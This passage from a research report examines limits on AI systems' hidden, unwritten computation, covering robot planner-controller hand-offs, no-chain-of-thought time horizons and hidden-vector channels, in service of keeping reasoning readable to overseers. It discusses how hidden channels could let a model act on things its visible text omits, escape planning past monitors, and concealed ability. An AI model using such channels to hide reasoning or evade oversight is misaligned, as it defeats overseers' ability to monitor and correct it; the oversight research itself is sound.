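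The π0.5 robot carries out 50 movements per second and computes them in one-second chunks. To produce a chunk, a smaller part of the network called the action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds. The planner, which writes the subtasks, runs less often than the controller, but Black and colleagues don't say how much less often. If the robot completes every chunk, it therefore acts for more than a second, on average, between subtasks.

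As with HybridAgent, a reused key-value cache would give the controller information that isn't in the subtask's text, so the equation holds only if the software processes the subtask afresh for the controller, without the request in the context. Some robot designs reuse the cache on purpose. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), a study of robot model speed, describes systems in which a large model updates its cache 5 to 10 times a second and a faster action model reads that cache directly. If the large model in such a system wrote subtasks, they would not act as text checkpoints.

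### What happens without the written subtask

Black and colleagues tested whether π0.5 needs its written subtasks by giving the controller different planners, or none. The robots worked in mock homes that were absent from the training data. They had four tasks: putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. Each version of the system attempted each task about ten times and earned points for completed steps, such as one point for picking up a dish and another for placing it in the sink. The paper shows the scores in charts, and its text gives the following order:

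| Planner | Subtask examples in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 writes subtasks | Yes | Best |
| A human expert writes subtasks | Yes | Below π0.5 |
| None | Yes | Second best of the models |
| None | No | Significantly worse |
| GPT-4 writes subtasks | Yes | Worst |

Much of the benefit came from training on subtasks, since the model kept a large part of it even when it wrote nothing during the task, though writing subtasks still helped. The two versions without a planner show the value of a planning step, but not what a robot loses by planning in words, because neither replaced the words with extra hidden reasoning.

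Hi Robot's tests have the same limitation, but they also show that short commands gave the controller enough information. Shi and colleagues gave robots requests for clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. When a human expert typed the commands, the controller carried them out almost flawlessly. Hi Robot's own planner chose the right instruction more than 40% more often than GPT-4o did as the planner. A controller that received the requests directly, without a planner, often ignored them, even though it had trained on the same kinds of requests. When the user asked it to clear away only the yellowish things, it tended to clear away everything.

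The scoring method also shows how the commands could help an overseer. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command fitted the user's request and the scene. Robots without a planner produced no commands to judge, so the evaluator had to infer their intentions from their movements.

A written subtask is informative only if the controller follows it. Black and colleagues measured this by asking the robot to move one of five objects and placing the correct one farther away than the others. A robot that ignored the words would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. π0.5 followed instructions more reliably as the researchers trained it in more homes. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a later study of planner-and-controller systems, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) gave a small controller extra training in the simulated environment they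 used for testing. It did worse than the controllers without that training, especially on long tasks. They think the extra training made it less responsive to differently worded instructions. A developer could therefore weaken a text checkpoint used for oversight without changing the planner or how often it writes.

### Passing a vector instead of words

In *From LLMs to Actions*, Shentu, Wu and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison of text and vectors. They wanted robots to learn behavior that people can't easily describe, such as dancing to a song. Their method, Latent Codes as Bridges, adds a new marker to the vocabulary of a seven-billion-parameter language model. When the model writes this marker, the software takes the model's final vector at that position, converts it to the size the controller expects, and passes it on as the goal.

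Training adjusts the language model and the controller together, so the model can learn to produce whatever vector leads to better movements. Shentu and colleagues found that they also had to keep each vector close to the vector for a written description of the goal. Their vectors may therefore contain less hidden information than vectors trained only for success.

They tested the method on Language Table, a simulated table where a robot pushes colored blocks. On the original tasks, the method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the existing controller, which received the instruction in words. On harder tasks, they also compared the method with planners that wrote commands for the same controller:

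- When the robot had to sort several blocks into a corner, the vector method did better than all the text planners, including GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images.
- When the robot had to work out which block an indirect description meant, a text planner that the researchers had trained on these tasks did as well as a controller that received the correct instruction. The vector method matched or exceeded this.

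The advantage on the sorting tasks may not come entirely from the vector. The researchers trained the text planner only to produce the right words, but they trained the vector method on the robot's movements as well. They didn't test a text planner trained on the success or failure of the movements.

The second set of tests used CALVIN, a simulation in which a robot arm at a desk follows five instructions in a row and receives each one only after completing the previous one. The comparison system was 3D Diffuser Actor, which Shentu and colleagues also used as the controller in their own method.

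| Instructions completed | Controller alone | With Latent Codes as Bridges |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| At least two | 39.1% | 50.2% |
| At least three | 20.3% | 28.5% |
| At least four | 11.7% | 16.0% |
| All five | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| Average number | 1.42 | 1.78 |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vector either. GPT-4 had reworded the instructions, and the controller's own text encoder handles unfamiliar wording badly, so a language model could have helped just by understanding the new wording. The researchers did not include a text planner in this test, though one could have translated each instruction into familiar words.

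Their method also lets the language model write ordinary sentences while the robot works, such as "I will move the blue cube to the blue moon", before it produces the vector. Their trained text planner could write only commands. But the controller receives the vector, not the sentence, so an overseer could see a plausible explanation while the robot acts on something the sentence left out.

Figure's *Helix*, which controls the upper body of a humanoid robot, also passes a vector between two models. A seven-billion-parameter model takes in camera images, the robot's state and the user's instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and compresses everything relevant to the task into one vector. An 80-million-parameter controller combines the latest vector with new images and produces movements 200 times a second. Training gradients pass from the controller back through the vector into the larger model.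 Sheffield and colleagues' rule forbids such gradients at a readable point, although a controller this small might fall outside a disclosure scheme for general-purpose models.

Figure reports that robots running Helix, which was trained on about 500 hours of demonstrations, picked up thousands of household objects that were not in the training data. Figure also reports that two robots put away groceries together, following natural-language instructions such as "Hand the bag of cookies to the robot on your right". It reports no comparison with a version of Helix that passes text instead of a vector, so these results don't show how much the vector contributed. According to the blog post *Slow Token, Fast Action* (2026), a newer version, Helix 02, still uses a vector, updated about ten times a second, and adds a third network that keeps the robot balanced.

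Some of the reported gains from vectors come from running the two levels at different speeds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes HiRT, in which a slow vision-language model guides a fast controller through hidden vectors. HiRT doubled the control rate and raised success on tasks with moving objects from 48% to 75%. But running the levels at different speeds doesn't require vectors. Hi Robot also runs its planner more slowly than its controller, and passes only words.

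Vectors have practical drawbacks for robot designers too. *Libra-VLA* (2026), which proposes a different two-level design, argues that a vector goes out of date as the scene changes and is hard for people to interpret. Text can also go out of date, but a person can read and correct it. To handle outdated vectors, Figure trains its controller on slightly old ones, like those it will receive in use. *Physical AI* describes the main trade-off as between language, which allows correction, and hidden vectors, which let developers train both levels together.

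### Limits measured in seconds

These systems suggest that developers could state the limit as the longest time a robot may act before the planner writes another subgoal, without counting layers or latent steps.

| System | What the planner passes | Time between hand-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot | Text | 1 second, or less if the user speaks |
| π0.5 | Text | More than 1 second on average, if the robot completes each chunk |
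| Hu and colleagues' recommended setting | Text | 4–8 seconds |
| Latent Codes as Bridges | Vector | 40 control steps on Language Table |
| Helix | Vector | 0.11–0.14 seconds |

Hu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested how such a time limit affects performance. They used versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 as planners and Google's robot models as controllers, mostly on simulated tabletop tasks. Long gaps between subtasks greatly reduced success on tasks with several steps because the robot ran out of time. Shorter gaps generally improved performance, and the main reason not to write subtasks more often is that running the planner more takes more compute. Hu and colleagues recommend gaps of four to eight seconds, which save compute with very little loss in performance.

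They also compared ways of deciding when the planner should write again. A success detector that checked whether the robot had finished its subtask worked best, even when it made a moderate number of mistakes. Letting the planner predict how long each subtask would take worked worst, probably because the controller's speed varies unpredictably. But only a fixed timer limits how long the robot can act before the planner writes again. With a success detector alone, a robot that keeps failing could continue the same subtask indefinitely, so a developer would need to add a timer.

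Limiting the time a robot spends on a subtask doesn't necessarily limit the depth of its hidden computation. In π0.5, the controller starts each chunk of movements from new camera images, the robot's current position and the subtask, and doesn't carry over hidden vectors from the previous chunk. The longest hidden chain for a chunk is at most 11 passes, one through the main network and ten through the smaller action expert, whether the robot works on the subtask for a second or a minute.

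According to Figure's description, Helix has an even shorter hidden chain, only two passes long. The large model computes each new vector from the current images and instruction, not from the previous vector, and the controller then runs once per movement. Helix would therefore meet a strict limit on hidden depth even though it never writes a subgoal, so a developer who wants readable subgoals has to require them separately.

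A time limit would be a poor substitute for a depth limit in a software agent. If an agent took, say, 100 latent steps per second, it could build a hidden chain of 800 steps in eight seconds, and faster chips would lengthen that chain under the same time limit. A robot has to move physical objects, so a time limit restricts how much it can change between two written subtasks, and faster chips affect this much less. People might still be unable to intervene in time, since a robot can drop a glass in less than a second. A program that checks each command before the controller receives it could prevent some mistakes.

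The short chains also depend on how the robot stores its memory. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the planner updates a memory of the task at every step before it writes the next subtask. If this memory consisted of vectors, the chain could grow throughout the task, as it does in HybridAgent, even though the robot writes a subtask at each step. The planner can also do more computation before it chooses a subtask, and a time limit on the controller's work wouldn't limit how much of that computation stays hidden.

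### Why movement may need less hidden planning

Controllers may need so little from the planner mainly because they receive camera images. A controller moving a plate doesn't need to store its progress, because the next image shows where the plate is. The physical scene holds the intermediate results, and both the planner and the controller can observe it. A software agent that works out half of a proof in latent steps has no such outside record unless it writes one.

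Movement is also easier to divide into short pieces with familiar names. The subtasks in π0.5 come from labels that people attached to recorded robot movements, which Physical Intelligence then used to train the controller. The planner mostly has to choose the right skill for the moment. Some systems use even smaller pieces. *Physical AI* describes RT-H, a robot system whose written instructions include single motions such as "move arm forward", which people can correct while the robot works. An abstract argument may have no equivalent set of short, named steps, especially if the solution is new.

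Words still leave out details that matter for some movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, the successor to π0.5, point out that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the robot should grasp the handle, and that words may not capture what a neatly folded shirt looks like. They therefore also give the controller labels for the desired speed and quality of the work, and an image of how the scene should look when the robot has made progress. An image generator with 14 billion parameters creates this image from the subtask and the current camera images.

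The hand-off can still be readable with these additions, since a person can look at the generated picture and see where the gripper is supposed to go. Training also rewarded the image generator for matching real camera frames from the end of each subtask, not for helping the controller, so there was little pressure to hide a code in the pictures. Sheffield and colleagues' rule allows images as well as words, provided that training doesn't turn them into something else. Ai and colleagues thus used pictures to supply details missing from the words, without passing an unlabeled vector between the planner and the controller.

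But the robot results don't show that planning would work as well under a limit. Hu and colleagues ran the same planners with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model drafts, criticizes and revises its answer before it writes a subtask. Thinking improved success on every type of task, and it helped more on long tasks than on short ones. With thinking on, the planner's size made little difference. Extra reasoning therefore helped the planner, which decides what to do next and is the part of the robot that most resembles a software agent.

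## What models can do without writing, and what a hidden channel adds

A limit on hidden computation doesn't reduce an agent's ability if the agent can do the same work within the limit. To study this, some researchers prevent a model from writing any reasoning and measure what it can still do in a single forward pass, the tightest limit any current design imposes. Others add a hidden channel to an ordinary model, let it write as usual, and measure how much it improves.

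### No-CoT time horizons

A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that it completes at a set success rate without writing a chain of thought. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) presents a suite of tasks for measuring it. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a person, record how often the model succeeds, and fit a curve of success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

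A follow-up post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, tested Astra on 37 of these benchmarks in September 2026. In 31 of them, the model answers with a single token, so it does all its work in one pass. These include exam questions, competition mathematics, number puzzles, chess, and detecting sabotage by other AI systems. In the other six, the model writes something longer, such as a program, and can work out part of the problem as it writes.

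To suppress written reasoning, the researchers set Astra's reasoning effort to low and told it not to plan, check or reconsider, and to give the answer as its first token. Astra complied almost perfectly and produced no hidden reasoning tokens.

GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a 50% horizon of about 3 minutes. The post puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which is based only on mathematics. Gould and colleagues had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the new estimate is right, Astra reached 30 minutes about three years early.

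The scores on individual benchmarks show the change more directly:

| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

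Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 points. Astra had a slightly different prompt, which helped it answer without reasoning. GPT-5.5 might also have done better with that prompt, though probably not by enough to close gaps of 50 points.

Overseers can also do some reasoning without writing it down. In a test of catching AI systems that deliberately underperform, without written reasoning, Astra caught 73% of cases and GPT-5.5 caught 18%, both at a 1.5% false alarm rate.

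### Why Astra's horizon is uncertain

Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite has few long tasks it might fail. The fitted curve is therefore almost flat, and the real data alone give a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper bound. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered, the estimate was 9.2 minutes.

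The estimate depends heavily on how many imaginary benchmarks they add. Adding one set of two-hour tasks gives 1.1 hours, and adding twenty sets of increasing length gives 16 minutes. A reader objected that the curve fitted to the real data doesn't predict scores of zero on long tasks, so the assumption of zero scores needs other support. The researchers replied that the curve isn't very informative when a model has mastered most of the tasks, and that Astra still does badly on some short puzzles, so failure on much longer ones is a reasonable guess.

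The slope matters as well as the midpoint. With the imaginary benchmarks included, the reported fit corresponds to roughly

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.55)

where t is the human working time in minutes. At one minute the formula gives 83%, so Astra would still fail about one in six tasks that take a person a minute. Its 80% horizon is only about 1.5 minutes. At two hours the formula gives 26%, even though the researchers assumed a score of zero on their imaginary tasks of that length. One curve evidently fits these tasks badly.

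Human time is probably a poor measure of how hard a task is for a single pass. Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds on KenKen and 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. A person has to read such a record line by line, while a transformer processes all of it in parallel.

Commenters on the post disagreed about how much this should worry an overseer. One argued that even four minutes is long enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to investigate, and that an agent on a long task could do this repeatedly. Another thought that, if the figures are representative and Astra wasn't concealing ability, 15 to 60 minutes was too short to plan an escape past good monitors, but still found the trend extremely concerning.

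Their disagreement depends partly on whether hidden thoughts can accumulate. In an ordinary transformer they accumulate only through text, so many separate minutes of hidden thought don't combine into an hour of hidden planning. A long hidden chain would let them accumulate without text.

### How much of the increase depth could explain

Astra provides a rough upper estimate of how much the horizon grows with each added layer, which would help a developer choose a depth limit. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra may be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, since those may have been no deeper than GPT-4. The horizon grew from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40, a 5- to 13-fold increase. If extra depth caused all of that growth, the horizon would double with every 1.2- to 1.6-fold increase in depth.

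Depth almost certainly didn't cause all of it, since Astra was also trained differently from GPT-5.5. Any comparison between generations of models has this problem, because models with more layers usually also have more parameters, newer data and longer training.

An estimate based on layers might not apply to loops either. An added layer brings new parameters, which can hold new facts and procedures, while a loop reuses existing ones, which suggests that a loop should add less. But a loop might add more for a question that requires several facts in a row. If the network stores the second fact in an early layer and only works out which fact it needs in a late one, an ordinary pass runs the early layer too soon to retrieve it. A second loop runs the early layer again and can retrieve the fact then.

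### Folding written steps into one pass

A model can also learn to do more unwritten work without any extra depth. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) showed this in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* by deleting tokens from the beginning of each written solution, a few more at each training stage, until only the answer was left. Coconut later used a similar schedule, but here nothing replaces the deleted steps.

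Each deletion changes the task abruptly, so training removed slightly more tokens than scheduled on a small fraction of examples, which prepared the model for the next stage. Deleting 16 tokens at a time instead of 8 gave worse results.

GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters, solved none of the problems that multiplied two nine-digit numbers when it was trained directly on the answers. When it wrote out all the steps, it solved 100%, using 246 tokens per solution. After the gradual schedule, it solved 99% and ran 11 times as fast as when it wrote out the steps. It wrote no intermediate results, but it still wrote the answer one digit at a time, so it had more than one forward pass to compute it.

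On the GSM8K word problems, the schedule recovered only part of what written reasoning adds:

| Model | Answers only | Steps folded in | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to do eleven-digit multiplication without writing any steps, but with some steps still written, it kept over 70% accuracy at four times the speed. The training was narrow, with 808,000 examples for each size of multiplication problem, so the experiments don't show that a general-purpose model could learn to do an agent's varied reasoning without writing it out.

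These results do show that a depth limit doesn't determine how much a model can do unseen. GPT-2 Small had 12 layers before and after training, so its NLS depth stayed the same. An agent under a fixed limit could stop writing down steps it used to write, and its reported depth would not change.

A model can also gain from extra positions in the text. In tests of Astra, researchers added meaningless filler to some questions, such as the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. With 500 filler tokens, its score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points, still without any written reasoning. The network can use the extra positions for parallel work whose results feed into the last position. The software processes the whole prompt together, so the filler adds almost nothing to the length of the hidden chain. Filler raised the score on graduate-level science by only about 4 points and lowered it on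 a test of strategic scheming. An agent's prompt often contains thousands of tokens of logs and files, which might serve the same purpose.

### Where planning in one pass breaks down

Planning should be harder to fit into one pass, since each step depends on the last. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this in *The Depth Ceiling* with puzzles that require a known number of dependent steps. Each puzzle describes a star-shaped network, with several branches of equal length running out from a center. The model is given all the links and the name of the point at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. No local clue reveals the answer, so the model has to trace the whole branch.

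They trained each model on puzzles of a single length and rewarded only the final answer. They counted a length as solved if the model beat random guessing by a statistically clear margin for at least one number of branches, which is a generous standard. The results were:

- An eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, managed three steps. Adding layers didn't help.
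- GPT-4o and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 managed five after further training.
- GPT-5.4, which outsiders can't train, managed seven with worked examples in its prompt.

Larger models did much better on puzzles with many branches but only slightly better on puzzles with long ones. When Xu and colleagues let a model write out its steps, it solved 20-step puzzles, the longest they tried, after only 20 training updates.

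The limit seems to come from training, not from the layers. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could then solve puzzles of up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps in one pass because their training mixed easy and hard puzzles. When the reward depends on a whole hidden chain being right, a model that can't yet do any of it gets no signal to learn from. Easier puzzles provide that signal, much as Deng and colleagues' gradual deletions did. A developer could therefore extend a model's hidden planning by changing the order of its training examples.

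Xu and colleagues treat the ceiling as support for monitoring written reasoning, but newer models have weakened this evidence. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups with perfect accuracy. Following a chain is a different task from choosing a branch, and a network can do it in fewer rounds than there are lookups. It can find the entry two places ahead of every entry, then combine those results to find the one four places ahead, and so on, so that ten lookups take about four rounds. Nobody has shown whether Astra does this.

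Hidden planning also appears without special training. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. In Qwen3 models, this ability grew with model size. But in rhyming poetry, even the large models did not use the planned rhyme to choose the words before it.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

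These experiments remove writing and add nothing in its place. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, did the opposite: their model still writes ordinary text, but also passes a hidden vector from each token to the next. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft. An ordinary transformer discards its top-layer vector after drawing a token. Theirs combines that vector with the token to form the next input:

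next input = (W₁ h) ⊙ σ(W₂ e)

Here h is the previous top-layer vector, e is the vector for the token just drawn, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ maps each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token thus scales each entry of the hidden vector. Combining them this way adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

Computing the hidden vectors one position at a time would make training far too slow, so Wang and colleagues approximate the process:

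1. The network reads a passage in the ordinary way, with all positions in parallel.
2. The software moves every top-layer vector one position to the right, combines it with the token there, and runs the network over the whole passage again.
3. In some batches it repeats step 2.

The first 75% of training used ordinary single passes. In one version, another 22% used two passes and 3% used three, which raised the training computation to 1.28 times that of an ordinary model. In a stronger version, the last 25% used three passes, for 1.5 times the computation. Without any three-pass batches, the model became unstable when it ran for more passes than in training. Using three passes for 3% of training kept it stable for 30 passes.

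*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) widens the channel further. Each block of layers receives the final vector and can also look up what deeper blocks produced.

### How much the hidden channel improves results

Wang and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens and compared them with ordinary transformers. The table shows results after instruction tuning for the version with 1.5 times the training computation. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, and a model passes a problem if one of three attempts works. In the "second reading" column, the network also processes the prompt an extra time before writing.

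| Test | Ordinary, 400B tokens | Hidden channel off | Hidden channel on | Channel on, second reading | Ordinary, 1,000B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

With the channel on, the model beat the ordinary model trained on the same text by 1.1 to 2.6 points, and by 2.1 to 4.7 points with a second reading. The channel model used more computation in training, so an ordinary model trained on 600 billion tokens would be a fairer comparison, but the researchers did not train one. However, the ordinary model trained on 1,000 billion tokens used two-thirds more computation than the channel model and still did worse than the second-reading version on three of the four tests, so the extra training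 computation can't explain all of the gain.

The gains are modest and somewhat uneven. One point on MATH-500 is five problems. In the version that uses less compute, turning on the channel lowered the MATH-500 score by 0.6 points and raised the MBPP score by only 0.1. Before instruction tuning, the channel gave no consistent benefit on MATH-500, though it often shortened the model's written reasoning. This shortening weakened after tuning, perhaps because the tuning examples spelled out every step.

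All these models are small. Wang and colleagues expect larger networks to benefit more, because their top-layer vectors contain more information, but they haven't tested this. They acknowledge that the channel makes written reasoning harder to monitor, and suggest that researchers build tools that read the hidden vectors directly.

### Short chains seem to provide most of the gain

The model's hidden chain grows by one pass with every token, even though the model writes the whole time. Wang and colleagues point out that total depth grows at the same rate in an ordinary transformer, because each written token feeds the next pass. But in an ordinary transformer, every link in that chain is a word that overseers can read.

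One pass of their 24-layer model has a depth of about 1,800 steps by the NLS formula, using the longer context it received after pretraining. A 420-token answer would allow a hidden chain of about 766,000 steps, 45 times the upper bound for current open models.

A test that Wang and colleagues ran for a different purpose suggests that the model hardly uses this length. When a user returns to an old conversation, the software may have the text but not the hidden vectors. Recomputing them one by one would be slow, so Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the whole key-value cache from the text with a few parallel passes. On four MATH-500 answers averaging 420 tokens, three passes reproduced the cache to within about 1.2%, and the most likely next token matched 99.88% of the time. Using up to 32 passes improved these results very little.

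Three passes from readable text form a hidden chain of only about 5,500 steps. So for this model, software could discard the hidden vectors at a text checkpoint, rebuild them from the words, and continue almost unchanged. Under Redwood Research's rule, a shallower circuit counts only if it doesn't materially change the model's outputs. Whether a mismatch of about one token in 800 meets that standard is a matter of judgment.

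The chain is probably short because training never used more than three passes. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, with the channel on, could teach a model to build up results over hundreds of tokens. A developer could check for this by rebuilding the cache from text at regular intervals during training. If three passes stopped being enough, the model would have begun to depend on a longer hidden chain.

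### Which tasks a limit should affect most

In theory, a limit on hidden depth should hurt tasks with long chains of dependent steps and barely affect recall or searches that can run in parallel. Tests without writing partly support this. In the post on Astra, the average gain over GPT-5.5 was 50 points on abstract reasoning benchmarks, 23 on puzzles and 14 on mathematics and science. But many tasks that rely on knowledge had little room to improve, since GPT-5.5 already scored above 95% on some of them. Sudoku and KenKen, where a solver has to try a number, follow the consequences and often go back, remained among Astra's weakest benchmarks. Competition mathematics also looks serial, but it improved with filler tokens, which add only parallel computation.

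The pattern is weaker for the hidden channel. Averaged over the three versions that Wang and colleagues tuned, switching it on added 3.1 points on GSM8K, 1.6 on MATH-500, 1.3 on HumanEval and 0.9 on MBPP. They saw little difference on creative writing and instruction following. Scores rose more in mathematics than in programming, as the theory would suggest, but they rose less on MATH-500 than on GSM8K, the easier mathematics test.

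One reason may be that a model with a hidden channel can still write. Text already gives it as many dependent steps as it needs, so the channel can only save words or preserve details that the words leave out. Mistral 7B lost 30 points on GSM8K when it had to answer at once, without writing out any steps, which is far more than any of Wang and colleagues' models gained from the hidden channel. A limit that leaves an agent free to write should therefore reduce its ability much less than a ban on writing would, though the agent would have to write more.

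This comparison covers only short problems and small models. HybridAgent had its largest gains on web tasks, where an agent makes many decisions in a row, although a difference in rewards may explain some of those gains. Nobody has yet measured how the same capable agent's success on long tasks changes when its hidden channel is reset at different intervals.
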